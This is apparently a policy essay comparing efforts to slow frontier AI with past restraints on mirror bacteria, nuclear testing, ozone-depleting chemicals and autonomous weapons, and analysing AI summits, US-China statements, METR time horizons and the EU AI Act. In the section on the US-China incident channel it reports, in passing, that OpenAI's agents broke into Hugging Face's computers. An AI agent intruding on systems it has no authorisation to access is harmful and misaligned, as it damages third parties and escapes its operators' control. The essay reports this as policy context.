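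The article said that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they were not extraordinarily dangerous. It also asked funders not to pay for such work, according to Common Dreams. This rejects the solution reached at Asilomar, where better safeguards allowed riskier experiments. The reason, according to Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, is that containment might become impossible after the first successful experiment, so there would be no experience from which to adjust the rules.

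Funders have responded faster than scientific institutions. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy announced a similar refusal in November 2025. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found that Britain's main public funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but as of February 2026 no major scientific body had declared one. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a two-day workshop that produced a long list of open questions but, by design, no joint recommendation.

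Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, said in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Estimates in the 2024 technical report put them 10 to 30 years away. Researchers can test some of these claims without making a mirror cell, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. One British research centre is offering grants for such work.

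The harder dispute is over the mirror ribosome, the structure that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to go on, since a mirror ribosome could make long-lasting drugs more cheaply than chemists can. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas ranks mirror life about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, but even he suggested at the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, argues against drawing a line just before the disaster, because overstepping it even slightly would put the world at risk.

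Refusing to build a whole mirror bacterium has been easy so far, because nobody can build one and few people see a use for one. Drug developers would lose something by giving up the mirror ribosome, so funders who refuse to support work on it are likely to meet resistance. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders coordinate their restrictions and that suppliers screen customers who order critical materials. Supplier screening would matter more if companies began funding the work themselves.

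No group is known to be building a mirror organism, though Kalra and colleagues say that some laboratories have stated it as a goal. They recommend that the United States work closely with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. Amodei, by contrast, would let democracies slow AI development only as far as their lead allows. Both positions make sense, because a country gains nothing by being second to make an uncontrollable germ but may lose a great deal if a rival is first to build a powerful AI system and can control it.

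### How far the comparison with AI goes

| Work | Who could do it | Who paid | Commercial reward at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A growing number of molecular biology laboratories | Mostly the NIH | Promising but years away |
| Heritable genome editing | Laboratories with access to a fertility clinic | Public funds for basic research, private money for clinical plans | Small, now attracting start-ups |
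| More dangerous viruses | Specialised high-containment laboratories | Largely governments | Little |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Public grants until about 2019 | None for the organism, some for its parts |
| Frontier AI | A few developers with huge amounts of computing power | Investors and customers | Enormous and immediate |

Fewer organisations can develop frontier AI than can do the work in any other field compared here, except mirror life, which no organisation can create. Having so few developers should make a halt easier to arrange and monitor, so their number can't be the main reason AI has proved harder to slow.

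Money is a better explanation, because a biologist who lost NIH support often could not continue, whereas no single funder can stop OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's share sale alone raised roughly 2,700 times the amount Preventive announced. A government that wanted similar control over AI would have to withhold something other than grants, such as permission to train a model or access to chips. The American restriction on embryo editing suggests that withholding permission can stop privately funded work at home, though not abroad.

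Biologists could also work on something else during the seven months, because the 1974 letter stopped only two types of experiment in a large field. By contrast, a frontier developer's next model is its main product. The closest AI equivalent to the 1974 request would be a halt to one narrow kind of work, but the 2023 letter asked for much more.

AI companies have copied the containment levels more directly than any other part of this history. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biology's. But a biologist could often do the same experiment in a weakened strain, whereas a weakened AI model is usually less useful, because the abilities that make it dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. The rules also changed for different reasons. The NIH loosened its guidelines when experience suggested that the work was safer than scientists had feared, while Anthropic dropped its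 promise to pause as its models were approaching the threshold.

Mirror life comes closest to a case in which nobody would lose much by holding back. Mirror bacteria appear to offer little to anyone, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some possible AI systems may be like mirror bacteria. For example, a developer would lose few customers by promising never to build a program designed to copy itself across the internet beyond anyone's control. Automated AI research differs because developers already use it and expect to profit from it.

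## Agreements between states

Unlike biologists, who answer to funders and governments, states have no authority above them, so an agreement between states binds only those that join it, on terms they write themselves. Much depends on three of those terms. The entry-into-force rule sets which states must ratify the agreement (formally accept it, often after a vote in parliament) before it binds anyone. The decision rule determines whether members can outvote a minority or need consensus, meaning no member objects. The amendment rule sets how members can change the terms later and whether a change binds members that oppose it.

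| Agreement | What brings it into force | How members decide | How the terms change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Each government announces its own halt | Each for itself | Each for itself |
| Partial test-ban treaty, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ratify | No regular decisions | A majority must agree, including all three |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 members with two-thirds of world consumption ratify | A qualified majority if consensus fails | Faster cuts bind everyone, but controls on new chemicals bind only those that ratify |
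| Comprehensive test-ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named states ratify | An elected council votes, once the treaty is in force | A majority must agree, with nobody voting against |
| Weapons convention (CCW), new protocols | 20 states accept the protocol | Consensus | Consensus, and a change binds only those that accept it |

### Nuclear testing

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was alarming people in many countries. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and called on the West to do the same. The United States and Britain first completed their own series, then stopped when the three governments opened treaty talks in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union stopped after two last tests in early November.

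No state signed an agreement to pause nuclear testing. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

The halt in nuclear testing lasted almost 34 months. In July 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test again. He announced the decision on 30 August, and the Soviet Union carried out its first test two days later. It carried out more than 50 others that year, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the first Soviet test, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178.

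The unwritten moratorium on nuclear testing held for nearly three years, through a change of American president and without inspectors. But it gave an advantage to any government that secretly prepared to resume testing. A government that kept its test sites ready could resume with a long series of tests, while a rival that had let its sites run down needed months to respond. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspection.

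Disagreement over inspections also blocked a treaty. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake from far away, so the Western powers wanted to visit suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Explosions in the air, under water or in space were much easier to detect from outside. In August 1962 the United States and Britain therefore proposed two drafts, a complete ban with inspections and a partial ban without them, but the Soviet Union rejected both. By early 1963 the Western powers were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

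Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. By the following summer both sides had finished large series of tests and learned much of what they wanted from them, so they would give up less by accepting a ban. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a partial ban in only 11 days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August 1963. Because only those three had to ratify it, the treaty entered into force 66 days later.

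The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but not the arms race. Its members moved their tests underground and carried out many more. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. When other members called a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could veto it. A limit on releasing AI models might similarly shift their use to inside the companies that build them.

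The comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its drafters wanted it to bind every state able to build a bomb, so they listed 44 countries with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify it before it could take effect. India, which had said it would not sign, objected to being on the list and blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which did not need consensus and adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still required ratification by all 44 countries to take effect.

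Requiring many states to ratify an agreement before it takes effect is risky, even if each one is likely to ratify. If each state independently has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 86% for three states (0.95³) but about 10% for 44 states (0.95⁴⁴). Real decisions are not independent, since Pakistan, for example, watches what India does, but a state that waits for another can also hold up everyone else.

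The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. More than 170 countries have ratified, but nine of the 44 are still missing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has probably still strengthened the norm against testing, and only North Korea tested openly between 1999 and 2025. But until the treaty enters into force, its ban has no legal force and members cannot demand on-site inspections.

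### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It committed developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998, and gave developing countries ten more years.

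At least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 had to ratify the protocol before it could enter into force. This meant that small countries could not bring it into force alone and no single large country could stop it. During the negotiations, the United States proposed a threshold of 90%, which would have let Japan or the Soviet Union hold up the treaty. Under the two-thirds rule, the protocol took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989, when its members accounted for about 82% of consumption.

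The protocol limited trade to keep countries that stayed out from taking over the business that members gave up. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Restrictions on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, came next. In the earlier payoff table, these rules lowered the reward for racing while others held back, and they lowered it further with each new member. South Korea, a growing exporter of such products, joined in 1992. From 1990 a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs of switching, and China and India joined soon after members agreed to set it up.

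The protocol's most unusual feature is the adjustment, which lets members speed up the cuts for a chemical already covered. The change binds all members about six months after they receive formal notice, without new ratifications. Members must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. The original rule also required the majority to represent half of the members' consumption. Since 1990, the majority has instead had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones, so neither group can impose a change on the other.

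Members of the Montreal Protocol have in practice adopted adjustments by consensus, but a country that objects knows it could lose a vote. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. An amendment, which adds new chemicals, is slower because it binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 members agreed to cut HFCs, another group of refrigerants, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

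Every UN member has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

A common objection is that the protocol succeeded because substitutes for CFCs were cheap, and there is much truth in it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that, on American estimates, the United States would have gained far more than it spent even if no other country had cut CFCs, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Progress under the protocol was also slower where substitutes were poor. Developed countries were due to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but strawberry growers and others had no good replacement. That year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than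 a third of its 1991 consumption.

But for many uses of CFCs, substitutes were not yet on sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when controls looked likely. A company would not spend heavily on a more expensive refrigerant while customers could still buy the old one. The agreement helped create the cheap substitutes that later made it easier to tighten its limits. Developing countries joined once there was a fund to pay them, which low costs don't explain either.

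For frontier AI, the adjustment rule would be easier to copy than the entry-into-force rule. Members could agree once on which activity to limit and then change the limit as the technology advanced. But an entry-into-force rule based on shares of computing power would work badly. The United States has an estimated seven-eighths or more of the combined computing power of the United States and China. A treaty that required its members to hold two-thirds of the world's computing power might therefore enter into force without China, which is the outcome Washington fears most. An AI treaty would probably have to require both countries by name, as the 1963 treaty did with its three. The list would need to be short, and each country on it would have a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

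A more capable model also has no obvious substitute. Safer methods of building one might serve as a substitute, and a firm limit could encourage companies to look for them, but they may not exist.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon identifies and attacks targets without human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose five existing protocols each cover one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. By the autumn of 2026 supporters of a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, had reason for optimism. In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Days later 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by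 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). At the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured binding rules or were open to negotiating them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The convention has 128 parties, and each can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold, a critic of the outcome, describes how the text changed during the last night. Supporters had wanted to negotiate a protocol. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and the proposal later became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to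 both. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions had disappeared.

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November by instructing a group of government experts to draw up an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". He has a small point, because the group's previous task was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. But the experts also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block them again.

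A new protocol would have bound only the states that accepted it, so the two powers could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Instead, the consensus rule let them stop other states from using this forum to make rules for themselves. If the 98 states all belong to the convention, they make up about 77% of its members, enough for the two-thirds majority in the original Montreal rule.

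Majority voting could also lead a powerful state to leave an agreement if it had joined only because it could block what it disliked. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this risk by allowing majority decisions only on chemicals that every member had already agreed to control.

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate it separately with whichever states are willing. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many armies. But in 2025, five countries bordering Russia decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. This approach would do less to slow frontier AI, because nearly all the work takes place in the United States and China.

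### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Their declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did not require them to limit anything, but it led to an international scientific report, and Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test models.

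The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closest to addressing limits. Besides the companies' promises about intolerable risk, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in a statement to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and broadened it to include jobs, investment, energy use and public access. About 60 countries endorsed the final statement, including China. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text dealt too little with national security.

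The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including China and the United States, whose support the summits had regained by reducing their demands. The declaration's initiatives were voluntary.

Anton Leicht explains this change in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. Britain kept the first summit focused on safety when few other governments cared about AI, but as more came to care, they brought their own priorities. He thinks a treaty would face the same problem, because negotiations take years and governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for. An agreement that begins with deepfakes and jobs may later be run by security officials who distrust everything their predecessors settled. An adjustment rule would help if governments changed their minds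 about how strict a limit should be, but much less if they no longer agreed on what the treaty was about.

The United Nations has tried to create a permanent forum for the discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can only advise, and the dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Because the assembly decides by vote, the United States could not block the panel's membership, which it voted against in February 2026, but it can ignore the results.

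### What Washington and Beijing have written down

The United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would have to include, have also dealt with each other directly. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Xi met President Trump in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Much less of what Xi and Trump reportedly agreed appears in both governments' written accounts.

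| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | Said aloud, or reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November. A channel for AI incidents. | Xi said that AI must develop under human control. The White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence". |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on humans in military decisions | Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed. The US Treasury secretary said that humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI. |

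*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts from both governments. They match almost word for word, except that China's version uses the term "AI" throughout, although the White House said both sides would use Trump's name for it. The difference is harmless, but it shows why a report of an agreement from only one side deserves caution.

The incident channel, which some people compare with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, is the most practical of these steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's, Washington might treat the break-in as the company's problem and not report it.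 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The November statement about military decisions comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC about it after returning from Shenzhen (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It goes beyond the 2024 agreement by covering all military decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", since a person who approves a list of targets every few seconds is still involved. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. China's account of the meeting called only for keeping AI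 "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

Bessent made his remark in a television interview on 20 November. That same night in Geneva, American diplomats were helping to weaken the text on autonomous weapons, which could have turned a promise of human involvement into law. The administration may see no contradiction, since it can want human involvement and still refuse to let a treaty define it. But its conduct in Geneva gives other countries better evidence of what it will accept than the interview does.

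None of the terms from September or November slows AI development, but they could still matter later. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the partial test ban. Both came out of the same effort to reduce the danger that the missile crisis had exposed, though the hotline did not produce the treaty.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, doubt that governments will agree on much before something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they call binding coordination "close to impossible" under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has little reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept outsiders' access to its confidential models. Other countries fear losing access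 to the technology, and international bodies can't enforce much. They argue that better summits would not remove any of these obstacles.

A crisis might push states to reach an agreement, because doing nothing would become harder to defend politically. One paper gives the examples of a financial collapse, a disaster with autonomous weapons and the loss of control over an AI system. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to new international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed, which the paper treats as a warning. It concludes that reforms after a crisis work best when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist.

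Their advice is to prepare several things in advance:

- short treaty texts that governments could adopt separately, with red lines for unacceptable risks
- public AI safety institutes with formal powers in a crisis, and conditions agreed beforehand for using them
- technical means of shutting down or repairing a dangerous model
- private channels between governments and between experts
- ways for companies to share information with governments
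- clear public explanations that avoid panic and false blame

Leicht reaches a similar conclusion and wants workable proposals "in the drawer" for a crisis meeting at two in the morning. He cites Versailles in 1919 as a reason to prepare them quickly. A rushed, angry negotiation there sidelined experts and produced a peace settlement whose mistakes destabilised Europe for decades.

The history of nuclear testing supports the case for preparation more strongly than it does the claim about crises. The 1961 confrontation over Berlin helped end a moratorium, while the 1962 confrontation over Cuba helped bring about a treaty, though both were dangerous and involved the same leaders. After Cuba, however, a draft treaty already existed that omitted the inspections that had caused earlier talks to fail, and both sides had recently finished their tests. An AI accident could just as easily persuade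 each country that it must race to build better defences, especially if each blames the other.

The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception to the Chatham House view. The ozone hole frightened people, but governments acted before it had caused a visible disaster and before scientists had established its cause. Two months before the hole became public, governments had also signed a general convention on the ozone layer, which gave them a forum and a text to build on.

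The Chatham House paper appeared four months before the Hugging Face incident. Within about ten weeks of that attack, the United States and China had agreed on one item from the list, a channel between governments. The attack may have helped bring about the agreement, although the timing alone can't prove it. The item that mattered most in 1963 was a draft that both sides could sign without first settling their hardest dispute. No such draft yet exists for the pace of AI development. Negotiators would need to find a limit that each country could check from outside, as the test-ban negotiators did when they left underground explosions for later.

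## Whether fast progress weakens deliberation

Fast progress may be one reason AI has been hard to slow. Talks on nuclear testing took almost five years to produce a limit that both sides could check. If talks on AI took as long, the models negotiators set out to limit would be many generations old by the time they signed.

The claim is that if interests and risks stay the same, faster progress makes collective decisions later, worse or less likely. Interests and risks have to stay constant in this comparison because fast progress usually comes with large profits and new dangers, either of which could delay a decision by itself.

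"Later" here refers to the state of the technology rather than the calendar. If a decision takes *T* months and some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* before the decision takes effect. If *d* falls and *T* stays the same, the decision comes later in this sense by arithmetic alone. The more interesting claim is that fast progress also makes the decision worse, or stops people from reaching one. But fast progress might instead frighten people into deciding faster. If *d* fell from seven months to four, a law that used to take 40 months would still take effect after the same growth in capability if it now took 23.

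### Where the idea comes from

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster progress makes this dilemma worse by shortening the time between the first visible harm and dependence. If harm becomes visible after two years and dependence sets in after five, a government has three years to act. At twice the speed, it has 18 months, though its procedures may take as long as before.

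Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* explains that Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible than in better forecasts, which he did not expect to solve the problem. He also did not think slow technologies were easy to control. A country that needs a decade to build a nuclear reactor needs at least as long to discover its flaws.

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant and others call the gap between technology and law the pacing problem. In a 2011 book, Marchant gave two causes: many laws are written as if the technology they govern will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. For example, a 1986 American statute let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, when few people kept messages on a provider's computer that long. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to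 0 to change the rule, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Email had been ordinary for years by then, so the speed of technological change helps explain why the rule became outdated but not why Congress left it unchanged.

Other writers worry more about who makes the decisions. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that liberal constitutions leave slow debate about general rules to parliaments and quick action to the executive. When events speed up, the executive gains power and parliament either delegates its authority or learns of decisions afterwards. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa adds that democracies need time to form majorities, and that politics, once expected to direct social change, now mostly reacts to it. He also describes a shrinking present, in which past experience is a reliable guide to the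 future for less and less time.

### How far AI moves while a law passes

METR, the non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays human experts to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work on its own.

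The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 50-fold in 40 months. If a model could manage six-minute tasks when officials published the draft, its successor could manage five-hour tasks when the law entered into force. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 1,000-fold, and the successor could manage tasks of about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

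The doubling times that METR (2026) published in January 2026 depend heavily on the period it measured:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 4-fold | 74-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 630-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 13,000-fold |

The 13,000-fold figure rests on the strong assumption that a burst of about two years will continue for more than three. The middle row fits the record better. METR estimates a time horizon of three and a half minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is roughly 200-fold growth in 35 months, compared with the 270-fold growth that a doubling time of 131 days would produce.

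Small errors in the doubling time have large effects over 40 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long human experts needed to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That is reassuring about the trend, but if the doubling time is four months, a 10% change either way puts growth over that period anywhere between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold.

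A 1,000-fold longer horizon also doesn't make a model 1,000 times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, the growth rate would be unchanged, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

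By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A legislature that had written the time horizon into a 2025 law would therefore have needed a new measure within about a year.

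As AI becomes more capable, a law goes out of date only to the extent that it describes the technology. A ban on fraud still works when fraudsters get better computers, but a law that lists dangerous abilities or sets a threshold for computing power may become outdated.

### The making and delay of the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems mainly by use. It banned a few practices and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. General-purpose models fit this scheme poorly because the same model might write poems for one customer and screen job applicants for another.

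EU member states agreed on their position in early December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their text mentioned general-purpose AI but left the Commission to settle most of the details later. The European Parliament's version, in June 2023, added duties for the makers of the underlying models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. French and German politicians had hopes for their countries' start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. After three days of talks in December 2023, negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for the most powerful, identified partly by a computing threshold.

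The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, 63 months after the original proposal. At one doubling every seven months, time horizons would have grown about 500-fold over those 63 months.

So the draft was out of date before it became law, as one would expect from the pacing problem. But lawmakers noticed and agreed on a new chapter about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and that chapter took effect on schedule.

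Most of the rules that were delayed had been in the Act from the start. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, so businesses were waiting for standards on high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, says that the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

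In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay the high-risk duties until it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Parliament and the member states rejected this flexible date and chose fixed ones. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 months for uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The two sets of duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would otherwise have applied.

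Speed is a poor explanation for this delay. Software that ranks job applicants changes more slowly than frontier models, yet its rules were delayed while the rules for frontier models started on time. The EU institutions took 40 months to pass the Act but only about eight to postpone part of it. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* connects the changes to a debate about how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection, which suggests that interests contributed to the delay as well as missing standards. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels only gave itself more time.

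### Expertise, agendas and emergency powers

Speed might also weaken deliberation by moving expertise into industry. Just Security reports that about 20% of new AI PhDs went to work for companies two decades ago, compared with around 70% by the early 2020s. By one count, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models in 2022. Money probably explains most of this shift. Google spent about as much on DeepMind in 2021 as the US government gave to all non-defence academic AI research.

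Speed makes it harder for experts outside the companies to keep up. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours. By 5 March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. If a specialist's forecast can look wrong after seven weeks, a parliamentary committee relying on expert evidence it heard last year is in a worse position.

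Some of the relevant evidence never reaches the public. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That information may lose its commercial value quickly, but a report delayed until then would describe obsolete models. METR could still publish its main conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Without the redacted evidence, lawmakers have to take that estimate largely on trust.

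Fast progress also produces frequent events, and governments tend to set their agendas around the latest one. The release of ChatGPT led to changes in the AI Act. The Omnibus, originally a package of delays and simplifications, gained bans on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material after people used xAI's model, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Both changes addressed real gaps, so lawmaking in response to events isn't necessarily worse, but it can lead governments to drop unfinished work. Governments at the Seoul summit agreed to prepare shared thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris summit nine months later focused on other subjects.

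American policy in 2026 looks much like Scheuerman's account of emergency powers replacing debate. The president acted through executive orders and a one-page accord, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without a prior vote in Congress. But American presidents have governed by order for decades on slow-moving subjects such as immigration, because Congress is divided. The European Union faced the same models and twice took its rules through its parliament, so a working legislature evidently makes a difference, even if speed favours the executive.

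The remaining mechanism is that more people come to depend on AI while governments deliberate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in less than two months, before most governments had considered whether to regulate it. Many voters' savings have since come to depend on AI shares. Each year of delay adds customers, employees and shareholders who would lose from a slowdown. This mechanism has better support than the others, but it works by changing people's interests, and the claim was that fast progress weakens deliberation even when interests stay the same.

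### Interests as the rival explanation

Another view is that fast progress is mostly an excuse for the failure to slow AI. Just Security argues that the companies and countries best placed to restrain AI are the least inclined to do so, while those that most want restraint have little power to bring it about. Companies want to release products, and governments fear driving innovation abroad. If that is right, attempts to slow AI would have stalled even if progress had been slower.

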